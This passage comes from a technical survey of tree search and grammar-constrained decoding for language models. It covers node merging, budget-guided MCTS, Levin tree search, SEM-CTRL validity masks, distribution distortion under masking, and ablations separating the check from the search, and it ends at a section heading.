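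Widening the tree makes this worse. Wang and colleagues expanded 1,000 nodes into 2 to 10 children each and grouped the children by meaning. The average group size rose steadily with the number of children per node. In a best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring prefix, going from five children per node to ten raised accuracy on GSM8K by only half a point.

Their remedy, called FETCH, merges child nodes that have the same meaning. A small model turns each new step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program groups steps whose lists are similar. Ready-made models of this kind were often insensitive to the numbers in a sentence, which matter in mathematics, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs further on pairs of solution steps. Each group then acts as a single node with the score of its best member, and the program can still continue from the other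 members later.

They tested merging with four search methods on three sets of mathematics problems, using models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It reduced the number of tokens in all 12 comparisons, raised accuracy in nine and lowered it in three. The savings were largest for Monte Carlo tree search. On GSM8K, merging cut the tokens per problem from 10,700 to 3,030, and accuracy rose from 83.8 to 84.5 percent. On MATH, it cut them from 59,000 to 20,300, and accuracy rose from 37.4 to 38.0 percent. Without merging, tree search was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate on MATH than a vote among ten independent samples, weighted by their scores, which used 2,440 tokens and reached 37.2 percent.

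Merging similar steps is risky when the program discards the duplicates. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) studied SSDP, which merges two sibling steps if their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.75, then permanently discards the unexplored children of one of them. With Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, the search ran out of steps to expand on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, even at the smallest budget of 3,000 tokens. Accuracy therefore stayed around 23 to 25 percent as the budget rose to 10,000 tokens.

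The same threshold worked far better with Llama 3.1 8B, which reached about 57 percent. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's representations of different steps are closer together, so the program wrongly marks different ideas as duplicates.

### Running out of tokens before finishing an answer

A search can also use up its budget on promising partial solutions without completing any. One reason is that the scores are noisy. Wang and colleagues found that a value network gave quite different scores to different correct solutions of the same problem, especially on hard problems. A search guided by such scores keeps switching between branches and leaves many unfinished.

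They reduced the noise by training the value network with the TD-λ targets described earlier and by averaging the predictions of two networks. On MATH, where they used only the averaging, the accuracy of Monte Carlo tree search rose from 37.4 to 39.4 percent. Adding merging raised it to 40.0 percent, with fewer than half the tokens of the original search.

Mahila and colleagues measured how often a search finishes any answer. They tested DPTS, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, on the MATH500 problems, with four children per node and a depth of up to 16 steps. With Llama 3.1 8B and a budget of 3,000 tokens, DPTS produced no finished answer on 74 percent of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, the share was still 31 percent. The larger budget also raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.4 to 45.5 percent.

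Whether a larger budget helps depends on how the search uses it. If the extra budget goes to adding children at every node, the search may have no more tokens than before for finishing answers. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a wider tree hit its token limit more often and had lower accuracy.

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, address this by letting the search take account of how much budget remains. An ordinary search behaves the same way with its first token as with its last, and it often starts new branches near the root when it can no longer finish them. Their method, Budget-Guided MCTS, keeps track of the share of the budget that is left:

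ρ = 1 − (tokens used) / (total budget)

It uses this share in three places:

- It multiplies the exploration bonus in the selection rule by ρ, so the bonus shrinks to zero as the budget runs out.
- It adds a bonus of (1 − ρ) · d / D to the score of each unfinished node, where d is the node's depth and D is the typical depth of a finished answer. Late in the search, this favours branches that are close to an answer.
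- It gives each node an option to write a new child, like the "widen" option in VerMCTS, but with a score equal to the average score of the existing children plus ρ times their variance.

Suppose the search has used 7,500 of 10,000 tokens, so ρ is 0.25. The exploration bonus is then a quarter of its normal size, and a node halfway to a typical answer gets an extra 0.375. If a node has two children that score 0.9 and 0.1, the score for writing a third falls from 0.66 at the start of the search to 0.54.

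Miyamoto and colleagues tested the method on the hardest level of MATH500 and on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, which together have 60 problems. A process reward model scored the nodes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Model and problems | Ordinary tree search | Budget-Guided MCTS |
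|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 33.3, 40.6, 43.0 | 39.3, 46.5, 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 61.9, 65.7, 65.9 | 66.2, 69.9, 71.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH500 | 70.4, 77.9, 79.1 | 78.4, 80.1, 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 3.9, 7.2, 8.9 | 7.2, 8.3, 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 15.6, 16.7, 16.7 | 15.6, 18.9, 18.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 24.4, 28.9, 30.0 | 26.7, 31.7, 35.0 |

The budget-guided search was ahead in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. Averaged over the three budgets, it also beat best-of-N sampling in all six rows, by between 0.7 and 3.9 points. The ordinary search never lost accuracy as its budget grew, so the decline that Ugadiarov and colleagues found does not always occur. The only two declines in the table are for the budget-guided search, and one of them, for Qwen2.5 7B on AIME, is a difference of a single answer over three runs.

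On AIME, the budget-guided search solved more problems than the ordinary search even though it left more without any answer, so its advantage doesn't come simply from finishing more problems. With Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 tokens, each search reached about 190 to 200 finished answers in total, but the budget-guided search got 103 correct and the ordinary search got 21. Since the budget-guided search solved only about four of the 60 problems, many of its 103 correct answers were probably repeated answers to the same few problems.

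It is also unclear how much each of the three changes contributes. When Miyamoto and colleagues removed the bonus for depth, accuracy on MATH500 rose in three comparisons and fell in three. Each result comes from only two runs.

### Choosing by probability, with a limit on the work

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, propose a selection rule that needs neither a scorer nor visit counts. They adapt Levin tree search, a 2018 method, to trees in which each action is a step of a solution. The program always expands the prefix with the lowest cost:

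cost(s) = (number of steps in s) / (probability of s)

The probability is what the language model assigns to the whole prefix. Long prefixes and improbable ones have high costs, so if the most likely branch keeps growing without finishing, its cost rises until the search switches to another branch. The program returns the first finished answer and stops.

This rule guarantees a limit on how many prefixes the search expands before it reaches a finished answer. The limit is the lowest ratio of number of steps to probability among the finished answers in the tree. If the answer with the lowest ratio has four steps and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the answer's probability is 0.0625 and the limit is 4 / 0.0625 = 64 expansions. If each expansion samples three steps, the model writes at most 192 steps.

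How useful the limit is depends on the probabilities the model gives to steps, which shrink quickly as steps get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the limit for four steps is about 270 expansions with ten tokens per step and about 18,000 with twenty.

The guarantee covers only answers in the tree, so it doesn't apply to a correct solution whose steps the program never sampled. It also ensures only that the search returns a finished answer, which may be wrong. In the shop example, the wrong answer "$100" is a single step with probability 0.4 and a cost of 2.5. "After" costs 1.7, so the search expands it first. But each complete worked answer has a probability of 0.06, which gives a cost of at least 33 if the working takes two or more steps. The search therefore returns "$100", well within its limit.

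Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a depth-first search in which the language model also judges its own steps. They used four small models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, on Blocksworld, PrOntoQA and a task of sorting five numbers by swaps. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 comparisons and equally accurate in the other seven. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, where it solved 70.4 percent of the problems and depth-first search solved 49.0 percent. They left out Monte Carlo tree search because they considered it too wasteful for small budgets, so the experiment doesn't show whether Levin tree search is better than Monte Carlo tree search.

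A larger budget can't make this search less accurate, apart from random variation in the sampled steps. The budget doesn't affect the order in which the program expands prefixes, and the program stops at its first finished answer. Extra tokens can therefore only produce an answer where there was none, so they can't correct a wrong one.

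## How can a validity check prune the tree without losing correct answers?

A search that prunes by probability can lose the correct answer, because a correct answer may contain improbable tokens. When a task has formal rules, a program can sometimes prove that no valid output begins with a given prefix. The search can then prune that prefix without losing a correct answer, provided every correct answer obeys the rules.

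### The exact constraint mask

A constraint mask is the set of tokens the search may use after a given prefix. The mask is exact if it allows a token whenever some valid output begins with the prefix followed by that token, and blocks it otherwise. With L for the set of valid outputs, y for the prefix and yt for the prefix followed by token t:

C(y) = { t : some output in L begins with yt }

Albinhassan and colleagues build their system, SEM-CTRL, on this definition.

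An exact mask removes no valid output. Each token of a valid output passes the mask, because a valid output, this one, begins with the prefix followed by that token. So if every correct answer is valid, every correct answer stays in the tree.

An exact mask also leaves no dead ends. It allows a token only if some valid output continues from there, so the search always has at least one allowed token until the output is complete. However, the output may never end. For example, a plan can have a robot pick up a block and put it down any number of times, and the mask allows each repetition because the plan can still be completed validly. If the program cuts the text off at a length limit, the result can be invalid.

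A mask can prune only the branches that its rules exclude. In the shop example, "$100" and "$96" are both well formed, so a format check would keep both.

### When the check is wrong

A check that is too strict removes correct answers, as top-k does. *TREECODER* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2025) uses a check to stop small models from surrounding their programs with explanations. The output must start with "def", the word that begins a Python function, and can't contain capital letters after the first line. Python's True, False and None begin with capitals, so the check blocks most programs that use them. Even so, with beam search, the check took Mistral 7B (a 2023 model) from producing almost no usable programs to solving 33.7 percent of a set of basic Python problems, because without it the model did not follow the instruction to write only code.

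A check that looks only for rules the text has already broken is too lax and leaves dead ends in the tree. In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the model fills an empty board with the rows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 2, 1, then starts the third row with 2, 3. No digit breaks a rule so far. But the third row still needs a 1 and a 4, and the last column already contains both, so no digit fits in the row's last cell. An exact mask would have blocked the 3, but that requires working out whether the rest of the board can still be filled, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

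Combining two exact checks can also produce a lax one. Suppose one rule allows the words "cat" and "dog", and another allows "cow" and "dog". Both rules allow c as the first letter, but the only word that satisfies both is "dog".

A further problem is that a grammar's units, such as words, numbers and brackets, often don't match the model's tokens. The word "pickup" may take two tokens, while a single token may contain both a quotation mark and a colon. A mask that allows only one way of splitting a word can force the model into a split to which it assigns low probability. Albinhassan and colleagues list every possible split in advance, which is practical because their tasks use a small, fixed set of words. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a more general tool that computes in advance which sequences of grammar units the model's tokens can produce. In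 that paper's tests, other masking tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

### From grammar to the state of the world

The simplest rules to enforce are those of a context-free grammar, in which each kind of phrase can expand in the same ways wherever it appears. Such grammars can describe JSON, a standard format for structured data, and much of the syntax of programming languages. An incremental parser reads the text as the model writes it, tracks unfinished parts such as open brackets, and lists what may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that a mask built from this list works with any decoding method, as long as the program can access the model's probabilities. With the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models write Java, Go, Python and JSON almost as quickly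 as without a mask.

A context-free grammar can require some a's, then some b's, then some c's, but it can't require equal numbers of all three. Princis and colleagues enforce equal numbers by applying two grammars at once. One requires as many a's as b's and the other as many b's as c's, so a string that satisfies both has equal numbers of each letter.

Albinhassan and colleagues instead use Answer Set Grammars, which attach logical conditions to the rules of a context-free grammar. In the letter task, the grammar counts the letters in each run. The rule that joins the three runs has two conditions:

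- Reject the text if the run of a's has size X and the run of b's does not.
- Reject the text if the run of a's has size X and the run of c's does not.

In "aabbcc", every run has size 2, so the text passes. Without the conditions, the grammar would also accept "aabccc".

The conditions can also refer to the state of the world. For Blocksworld, the grammar includes facts about the starting position, such as which block is on which, and a logic solver tracks how the actions change them. The action "pickup X" is legal only if the hand is empty, X is on the table and no block is on top of it. A context-free grammar for these plans would accept any block name after "pickup".

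### How SEM-CTRL searches

SEM-CTRL combines this check with a token-level tree search. A parse tree records how a grammar's rules produce a text, and a partial parse tree does the same for a prefix. A prefix can have several partial parse trees, so SEM-CTRL keeps them all. To test a token, it tries to extend each tree with that token and uses the solver to check whether the conditions still hold. The token passes if at least one extension satisfies them.

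Taken literally, this test is weaker than an exact mask because a partial tree can satisfy every condition and still have no valid completion, as in the Sudoku example. But Albinhassan and colleagues write that the solver examines all feasible extensions at every step, which would make the mask exact. The difference hardly matters in Blocksworld, since the robot can always put down the block it holds or pick up another.

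The mask changes three steps of the search:

- **Selection** uses PUCT with a masked prior. The program sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
- **Expansion** adds every allowed token, with no top-k cut. In the experiments, this gave each node between 1 and 15 children.
- **Evaluation** uses a greedy rollout in which every token has to pass the mask, so every completed rollout is valid.

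The reward then separates correct outputs from merely valid ones:

r(y) = 1 if y is valid and solves the task, and −ρ(y) otherwise

Here ρ measures the distance to the goal. In the letter task, it is the number of a's, b's and c's still missing from each run. In Sudoku, it is 1 for any unsolved board, with no partial credit. In Blocksworld, it is the estimated number of actions remaining, plus a penalty for long plans to discourage pointless repetition.

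SEM-CTRL uses the same kind of caching as the code search of Zhang and colleagues, and also stores the partial parse trees.

### One Blocksworld plan

One example problem in SEM-CTRL's prompt has four blocks. Blue is on orange, and red, orange and yellow are on the table. The goal is to put orange on blue. The table below traces the plan given as the solution.

| Actions so far | Legal next steps | Step in the plan |
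|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pick up red or yellow; unstack blue from orange | Unstack blue from orange |
| 1 | Put down blue; stack blue on red, orange or yellow | Put down blue |
| 2 | Pick up any block | Pick up orange |
| 3 | Put down orange; stack orange on red, blue or yellow | Stack orange on blue |
| 4 | End | End |

The search chooses these steps token by token. In this example, each word is one token. At the root, the mask allows only "pickup" and "unstack". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 to illegal tokens, the masked priors are 0.86 and 0.14, so the search tries "pickup" first.

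Suppose the rollout picks up red, stacks it on blue and stops. The estimate of the remaining distance comes from a simplified version of the puzzle in which actions never make a fact false, so a hand that was once empty still counts as empty after picking up a block. In this version, four actions remain: unstack red, unstack blue, pick up orange and stack it on blue. The reward is −4, ignoring the length penalty.

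If untried tokens start with an average of 0, as in the earlier pseudocode, "unstack" now looks better than "pickup", so the search tries it next. After "unstack", the mask allows only "blue", then only "orange". If this rollout puts blue on the table and stops, two actions remain and the reward is −2. Later simulations favour this branch until one reaches the goal and scores 1.

The mask prunes most of the tree here. With four blocks, the grammar alone allows 40 actions, which gives 2.56 million lists of four actions. The rules of Blocksworld allow only 88 of these. Three of the 88 reach the goal, because blue can go on the table, on red or on yellow before orange goes on top of it. Picking one of the 88 at random would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so a search or a good model is still needed.

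The mask can overlap with the reward by checking whether a plan has reached the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues say they keep the goal out of the general rules so that one set of rules can serve every Blocksworld problem. But in their example grammar, the word "end" is legal only once the goal holds, and no further action is legal after that. A plan that finishes with "end" is therefore correct, but valid plans can still fail because the grammar also lets a plan stop without that word.

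### A reachable answer may still go unfound

According to Albinhassan and colleagues, if a correct solution exists at some depth, "it remains discoverable". The search can reach that solution as long as the rules allow it and it fits within the length limit. But the search stops after a fixed number of complete outputs (200 for Blocksworld and 50 for the letter tasks), so it may end before finding the solution. With Llama 3.2 1B, a small 2024 model, every Blocksworld plan was valid, but about a quarter did not solve the problem.

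Masking makes the search more likely to reach an unlikely token in time. Suppose the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.1 and the needed one has 0.002. Masking the disallowed tokens raises its prior to 0.02. If the other allowed tokens have an average score that is 0.2 higher, and c is 1, PUCT first tries the needed token after roughly 100 simulations instead of 10,000. The search may still not reach a solution that needs several such tokens in a row.

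The check can also be slow. For the grammars in SEM-CTRL, checking time can grow exponentially in the worst case. In experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, checking averaged 123 seconds per problem on the letter tasks, 36 seconds in Blocksworld and 16 seconds on the Sudoku and graph-colouring problems. On the letter tasks, which had the deepest parse trees, that is about half a second per token the search generated. By comparison, in *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) found that XGrammar, a tool for context-free masks, added 0.3 milliseconds per token to a small model.

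Someone also has to write the rules, and a mistake in them can remove correct answers without warning. Albinhassan and colleagues suggest that language models could help write the rules. Tasks such as summarization have no precise rules to write down.

### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

An exact mask keeps every valid output, but it changes how often the model produces each one. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Only 1 percent of completions starting with A are valid, while all completions starting with B are. Because the mask allows both tokens, masked sampling picks A 90 percent of the time.

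A is much rarer among the model's valid outputs. The model produces a valid output beginning with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one beginning with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A begins 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8 percent, of valid outputs. Masked sampling therefore chooses A about eleven times too often, then forces the text into one of A's few valid continuations.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct probability of each token:

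Q(t | y) = P(t | y) · c(yt) / Σ_u P(u | y) · c(yu)

Here c(yt) is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely from the prefix yt. Masking replaces c with 1 wherever c is above zero, so it treats a token that almost always leads to invalid text the same as one that never does.

Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90 percent of the time. When they masked its output with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent. The model often began with 0, as it might for any binary string, and the mask then forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar with a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability. The string 00000 should appear once in 17 draws, but masking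 produces it half the time.

In a tree search, the distortion affects the priors and so the order in which the search tries tokens, but the rewards can correct this given enough simulations. Best-of-N sampling with a mask has no such correction during generation. Albinhassan and colleagues found that adding a context-free mask to best-of-N sampling with Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on the letter tasks from 46.3 to 39.6 percent, and they suspected this distortion was the cause. The same kind of mask raised accuracy on the Sudoku and graph-colouring problems, so the harm depends on the task.

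### Learning from earlier samples

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The model writes without constraints and the program discards invalid outputs, so the valid ones keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. This takes about nine attempts per valid output with A and B, and about a million if only one output in a million is valid.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, the program goes back through the output from the last token to the first and updates its estimate of c at each prefix. The new estimate is the sum of the model's probabilities for the next tokens, each multiplied by the current estimate of c for that token. This estimate is 0 for blocked tokens and 1 for untried ones. The estimates are therefore never too low, and they fall as the program finds more invalid branches.

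If all the invalid continuations of A fail at the next token, one sample through A is enough to lower its estimate from 1 to 0.01, and the next draw picks A with the correct probability of 8 percent. If the failures are spread across many deeper branches, the program has to visit those branches before the estimate falls that far. On program-writing and sentence-parsing tasks, Park and colleagues found that the model often assigned higher probability to ASAp's outputs than to those from masking alone.

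ASAp's estimates provably become exact as the number of samples grows without limit, but this can take a very long time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text, in which case ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling. After any fixed number of samples, some distortion can remain, because ASAp still draws each sample through the mask. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) removes this distortion by using rejection sampling instead and never revisiting the invalid prefixes it has found.

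### Moving effort between partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo is an older statistical method that works on several partial texts, called particles, at once. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) used it to enforce rules on language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended it to slower checks. Each particle starts with a weight of 1, and the program repeats three steps:

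1. **Extend.** Each particle draws its next token through the mask.
2. **Reweight.** The program multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. It also applies the results of slower checks, such as running the unfinished program.
3. **Resample.** When the weights have become very unequal, the program draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Promising texts get several copies and weak ones disappear.

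With ten particles, about nine begin with A and one with B. If A's invalid continuations again fail at the next token, each particle at A gets a weight of 0.01 and the one at B keeps a weight of 1. The nine at A then have a combined weight of 0.09 out of 1.09, which is the correct 8 percent. But there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten particles begins with B. The program then can't recover the missing branch because, unlike a tree search, it never goes back to an earlier token.

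Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four tasks. They used models from 2024: Llama 3 70B for data science programs and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the other tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs, except for molecules, where it shows an average drug-likeness score out of 100.

| Task | No mask | Grammar mask | Mask with corrected weights | Full method |
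|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planning goal | 6.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 41.9 |
| Designing molecules | 13.2 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 57.7 |
| Data science programs | 21.3 | – | – | 40.7 |
| Database queries | 53.1 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 |

The data science task had no grammar mask because the model already wrote grammatical Python. On the other three tasks, correcting the weights changed the scores by −0.3 to 3.9 points, so the distortion had a limited effect. The larger gains came from the slower checks and resampling. On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as a version without resampling that used ten times as many particles. Early checks saved computation by letting the program stop work on texts that were already failing.

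Alternatively, training can reduce the mismatch between the model and the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar without examples of correct outputs. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the score of masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points. On two of the tasks, it did at least as well as sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text.

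### Adding a length limit to the mask

With an ordinary grammar mask, a model can keep every prefix valid and still run out of tokens before the output is complete. TruncProof, a system by Kato and Tarashima, adds the token limit to the mask for JSON, allowing a token only if the text can still be completed within the remaining tokens.

To keep JSON output valid and within a token limit, the mask uses a precomputed estimate of the minimum number of tokens needed to finish each incomplete part of the text. Suppose the limit is 20 tokens, and the model has written 17 and is in the middle of a string. It needs one token for the closing quotation mark and one for the closing brace, so it can write one more token of content. The estimate can be slightly too high, because a single token may cover both closing marks. The mask can therefore block a few outputs that would just have fitted, but every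 output it allows is valid and within the limit.

Such a mask makes early choices more important, because a model that uses its tokens on spaces and line breaks has to close the text before including all the data. Kato and Tarashima therefore added a tree search with 20 simulations per token, greedy rollouts and backpropagation of the maximum score. A rollout's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities before masking. If the mask forces the model into an unnatural ending, those probabilities are low and the search tries another route.

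They tested it on 100 tasks that ask for data in JSON, limiting each output to 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference data, with the time per token in brackets. Both models are small, one from 2024 and one from 2023.

| Decoding method with TruncProof | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21 (26 ms) | 2 (19 ms) |
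| Beam search | 37 (61 ms) | 29 (37 ms) |
| Tree search | 58 (518 ms) | 41 (209 ms) |

All the outputs in the table were valid JSON. When tree search used XGrammar's mask instead, only 5 percent of Gemma's outputs and 9 percent of Llama's were valid, because that mask ignores the limit and left the model without room to finish. TruncProof's tree search was 11 to 20 times slower than greedy decoding. Kato and Tarashima did not test best-of-N sampling, which could have used the same score to choose among complete outputs.

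### Comparing searches under the same checks

Princis and colleagues built TreeCoder to run different search methods with the same constraints. An exact mask would require checking every token in the vocabulary, which would take too long, so TreeCoder draws a few candidates from the model and checks only those. If a needed token is not among them, it is lost, as with top-k. Users can therefore list tokens that TreeCoder must always consider. For the models that kept adding explanations, they put "def" on this list and raised the number of candidates from 5 to 25.

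Their main comparison used CodeLlama 7B, a 2023 model, on the basic Python problems. The checks covered syntax, comments and the public tests, while hidden tests helped decide whether the final program was correct. In a second experiment, they tuned each method's settings on 50 problems, with a target of 10 seconds per problem, then measured accuracy on new problems.

| Method | Accuracy, no time target (%) | Node expansions | Accuracy, 10-second target (%) | Actual time (s) |
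|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.7 | 316 | 58.4 | 3.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 61.4 | 332 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Beam search | 63.0 | 706 | 58.1 | 7.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 65.3 | 1,099 | 45.4 | 12.1 |
| ASAp | 68.9 | 1,158 | 49.9 | 13.9 |

Without a time target, ASAp and tree search, the two methods that learn from finished programs, did best. In this experiment a valid program also has to pass the public tests, so both methods learn to avoid beginnings that led to failed tests. But they used more than three times as many expansions as sampling, so part of their lead may come from the extra computation.

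With the time target, both fell behind. They generate one program at a time, while sampling, beam search and sequential Monte Carlo extend several at once, which uses the graphics processor more efficiently. Tree search took more than three times as long as sampling and solved 13 percentage points fewer problems.

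## How much of the gain comes from the validity check and how much from the search?

SEM-CTRL combines a validity check with a tree search, so its overall scores can't show how much each contributes. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore also tested the parts separately. Most of the improvement over plain best-of-N sampling came from the check, and without the check the search sometimes did worse than sampling.

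### Tasks and main results

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, on three groups of tasks:

- **Strings.** There were three tasks with 30 prompts each. The first asks for equal runs of a's, b's and c's, with up to 30 of each letter. The second asks for runs of a's, b's, c's and d's, with as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. The third asks for a string of a's and b's written twice.
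- **Puzzles.** These were 3×3 and 4×4 Sudoku boards and the colouring of graphs with at most five nodes. The published percentages imply 28 puzzles in total, ten boards of each size and eight graphs.
- **Blocksworld.** The 600 problems come from PlanBench, a standard set of planning tests. They have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps, according to Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

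Tree search and best-of-N sampling had the same limit on complete outputs: 50 for strings, 35 for graph colouring, 10 for the small Sudoku boards, 265 for the larger ones and 200 for Blocksworld. However, best-of-N with the 70B model in Blocksworld drew only 15 samples, about as many as SEM-CTRL needed on average, because 200 would have taken too much compute.

The reward here always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the accuracy of best-of-N equals its coverage. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last column gives the result for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, which gave one answer per problem.

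| Task | Best-of-N, 1B | Best-of-N, 70B | SEM-CTRL, 1B | SEM-CTRL, 70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a, b, c | 7.8 | 71.1 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Matching pairs of runs | 1.1 | 22.2 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| String written twice | 48.9 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Sudoku 3×3 | 0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sudoku 4×4 | 0 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
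| Blocksworld | 4.3 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 96.8 | 98.5 |

The 8B model with SEM-CTRL also solved every string task and puzzle. It solved 90.3 percent of the Blocksworld problems, compared with 27.3 percent for best-of-N.

Some of these differences are small. In Blocksworld, o4-mini solved ten more of the 600 problems than SEM-CTRL with the 70B model, and the difference was not statistically significant. In graph colouring, o4-mini's 75 percent is six graphs out of eight.

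Best-of-N had no validity check in this comparison, so the 1B model's gain from 4.3 to 74.0 percent in Blocksworld combines the effects of the check and the search.

### Separating the two in Blocksworld

To separate the effect of the check from that of the search, Albinhassan and colleagues ran each method on 50 of the Blocksworld problems with no check, with only a grammar for lists of actions, and with the full check on what the robot can do. Best-of-N with the 70B model drew 50 samples this time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, so each problem counts for two percentage points.

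| Model and method | No check | Grammar only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1B, best-of-N | 6 | 6 | 56 |
| 1B, tree search | 12 | 38 | 76 |
| 70B, greedy decoding | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 70B, best-of-N | 66 | 66 | 90 |
| 70B, tree search | 46 | 62 | 98 |

Most of the gain came from the full validity check. Adding it to best-of-N sampling raised the 1B model from 6 to 56 percent, and tree search added another 20 points. For the 70B model, the check added 24 points and the search added 8.

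Those eight points are only four problems. Even if tree search solved every problem that best-of-N solved plus four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The 20-point gain for the 1B model is ten problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Without a check, tree search with the 70B model solved 46 percent of the problems and best-of-N solved 66 percent, even though tree search could write up to 200 plans per problem and best-of-N only 50. The grammar narrowed the gap to four percentage points, and tree search solved more problems than best-of-N only with the full check.

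The credit each part gets depends on which is added first. For the 1B model, adding the search first gains 6 points, and then adding the check gains another 64. Adding the check first gains 50 points, and then adding the search gains another 20. Averaging the two orders credits the check with 57 of the 70 points. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives the check 38 points and the search −6, because the search does so badly on its own.

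In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Albinhassan and colleagues conclude that the validity check and the search improve results more together than the sum of their separate gains. For the 1B model, the check alone adds 50 points to best-of-N and the search alone adds 6, but together they add 70.

The check also depends on many attempts. Greedy decoding writes only a single plan. Under the full check, every greedy plan was valid, but only 6 percent of the 1B model's plans and 40 percent of the 70B model's reached the goal.

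In the table, the 1B model with SEM-CTRL also solved more of the problems (76 percent) than the 70B model did using best-of-N without the check (66 percent). This lead depended on the 70B model not having the check, because it solved 90 percent when its samples had to pass the same one.

### The same comparison on strings and puzzles

Albinhassan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the strings and puzzles with the 1B and 8B models. Each cell of the table shows the percentage solved by best-of-N, then by tree search.

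| Tasks and model | No check | Grammar only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, 1B | 19.3, 20.0 | 26.7, 27.8 | 71.5, 100 |
| Strings, 8B | 46.3, 36.7 | 39.6, 36.7 | 85.9, 100 |
| Puzzles, 1B | 0, 0 | 19.1, 32.1 | 76.2, 100 |
| Puzzles, 8B | 65.5, 82.1 | 77.4, 85.7 | 94.0, 100 |

Without a check, tree search with the 8B model scored almost ten points below sampling on strings and almost 17 points above it on puzzles. Including Blocksworld, there are six comparisons, and tree search won all of them with the full check. Without a check, it won three (one by less than a point), lost two and tied one.

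In these six cases, adding the validity check to best-of-N produced 65 to 83 percent of the gain from plain best-of-N to SEM-CTRL. The search might account for more of the gain on harder tasks, because in four of the six cases it reached 100 percent and could not improve further.

On the string tasks, every string that passes the full check has the right pattern, so the remaining mistakes are strings with the wrong number of letters. The search can reduce these mistakes because the reward counts the missing letters, which guides it towards the right length. Best-of-N has to draw that length by chance.

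The Sudoku results are weaker evidence about the search because so few boards pass the validity check. Even ignoring the digits given in the puzzle, only 12 boards of size 3×3 and 288 of size 4×4 obey the rules. The search could write up to 10 complete boards at the smaller size and 265 at the larger. Within those limits, a program that tried valid boards in random order without repeats, and without a language model, would find the solution at least 83 percent of the time for 3×3 boards and 92 percent for 4×4 boards.

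When the task requires only a valid format, the validity check works without search. In a test of writing JSON, a grammar mask with greedy decoding raised the share of grammatical outputs from 75.0 to 100 percent for the 1B model and from 96.9 to 100 percent for the 70B model. XGrammar's mask did equally well. The test did not measure whether the data in the JSON was correct.

### Did pruning cause the losses?

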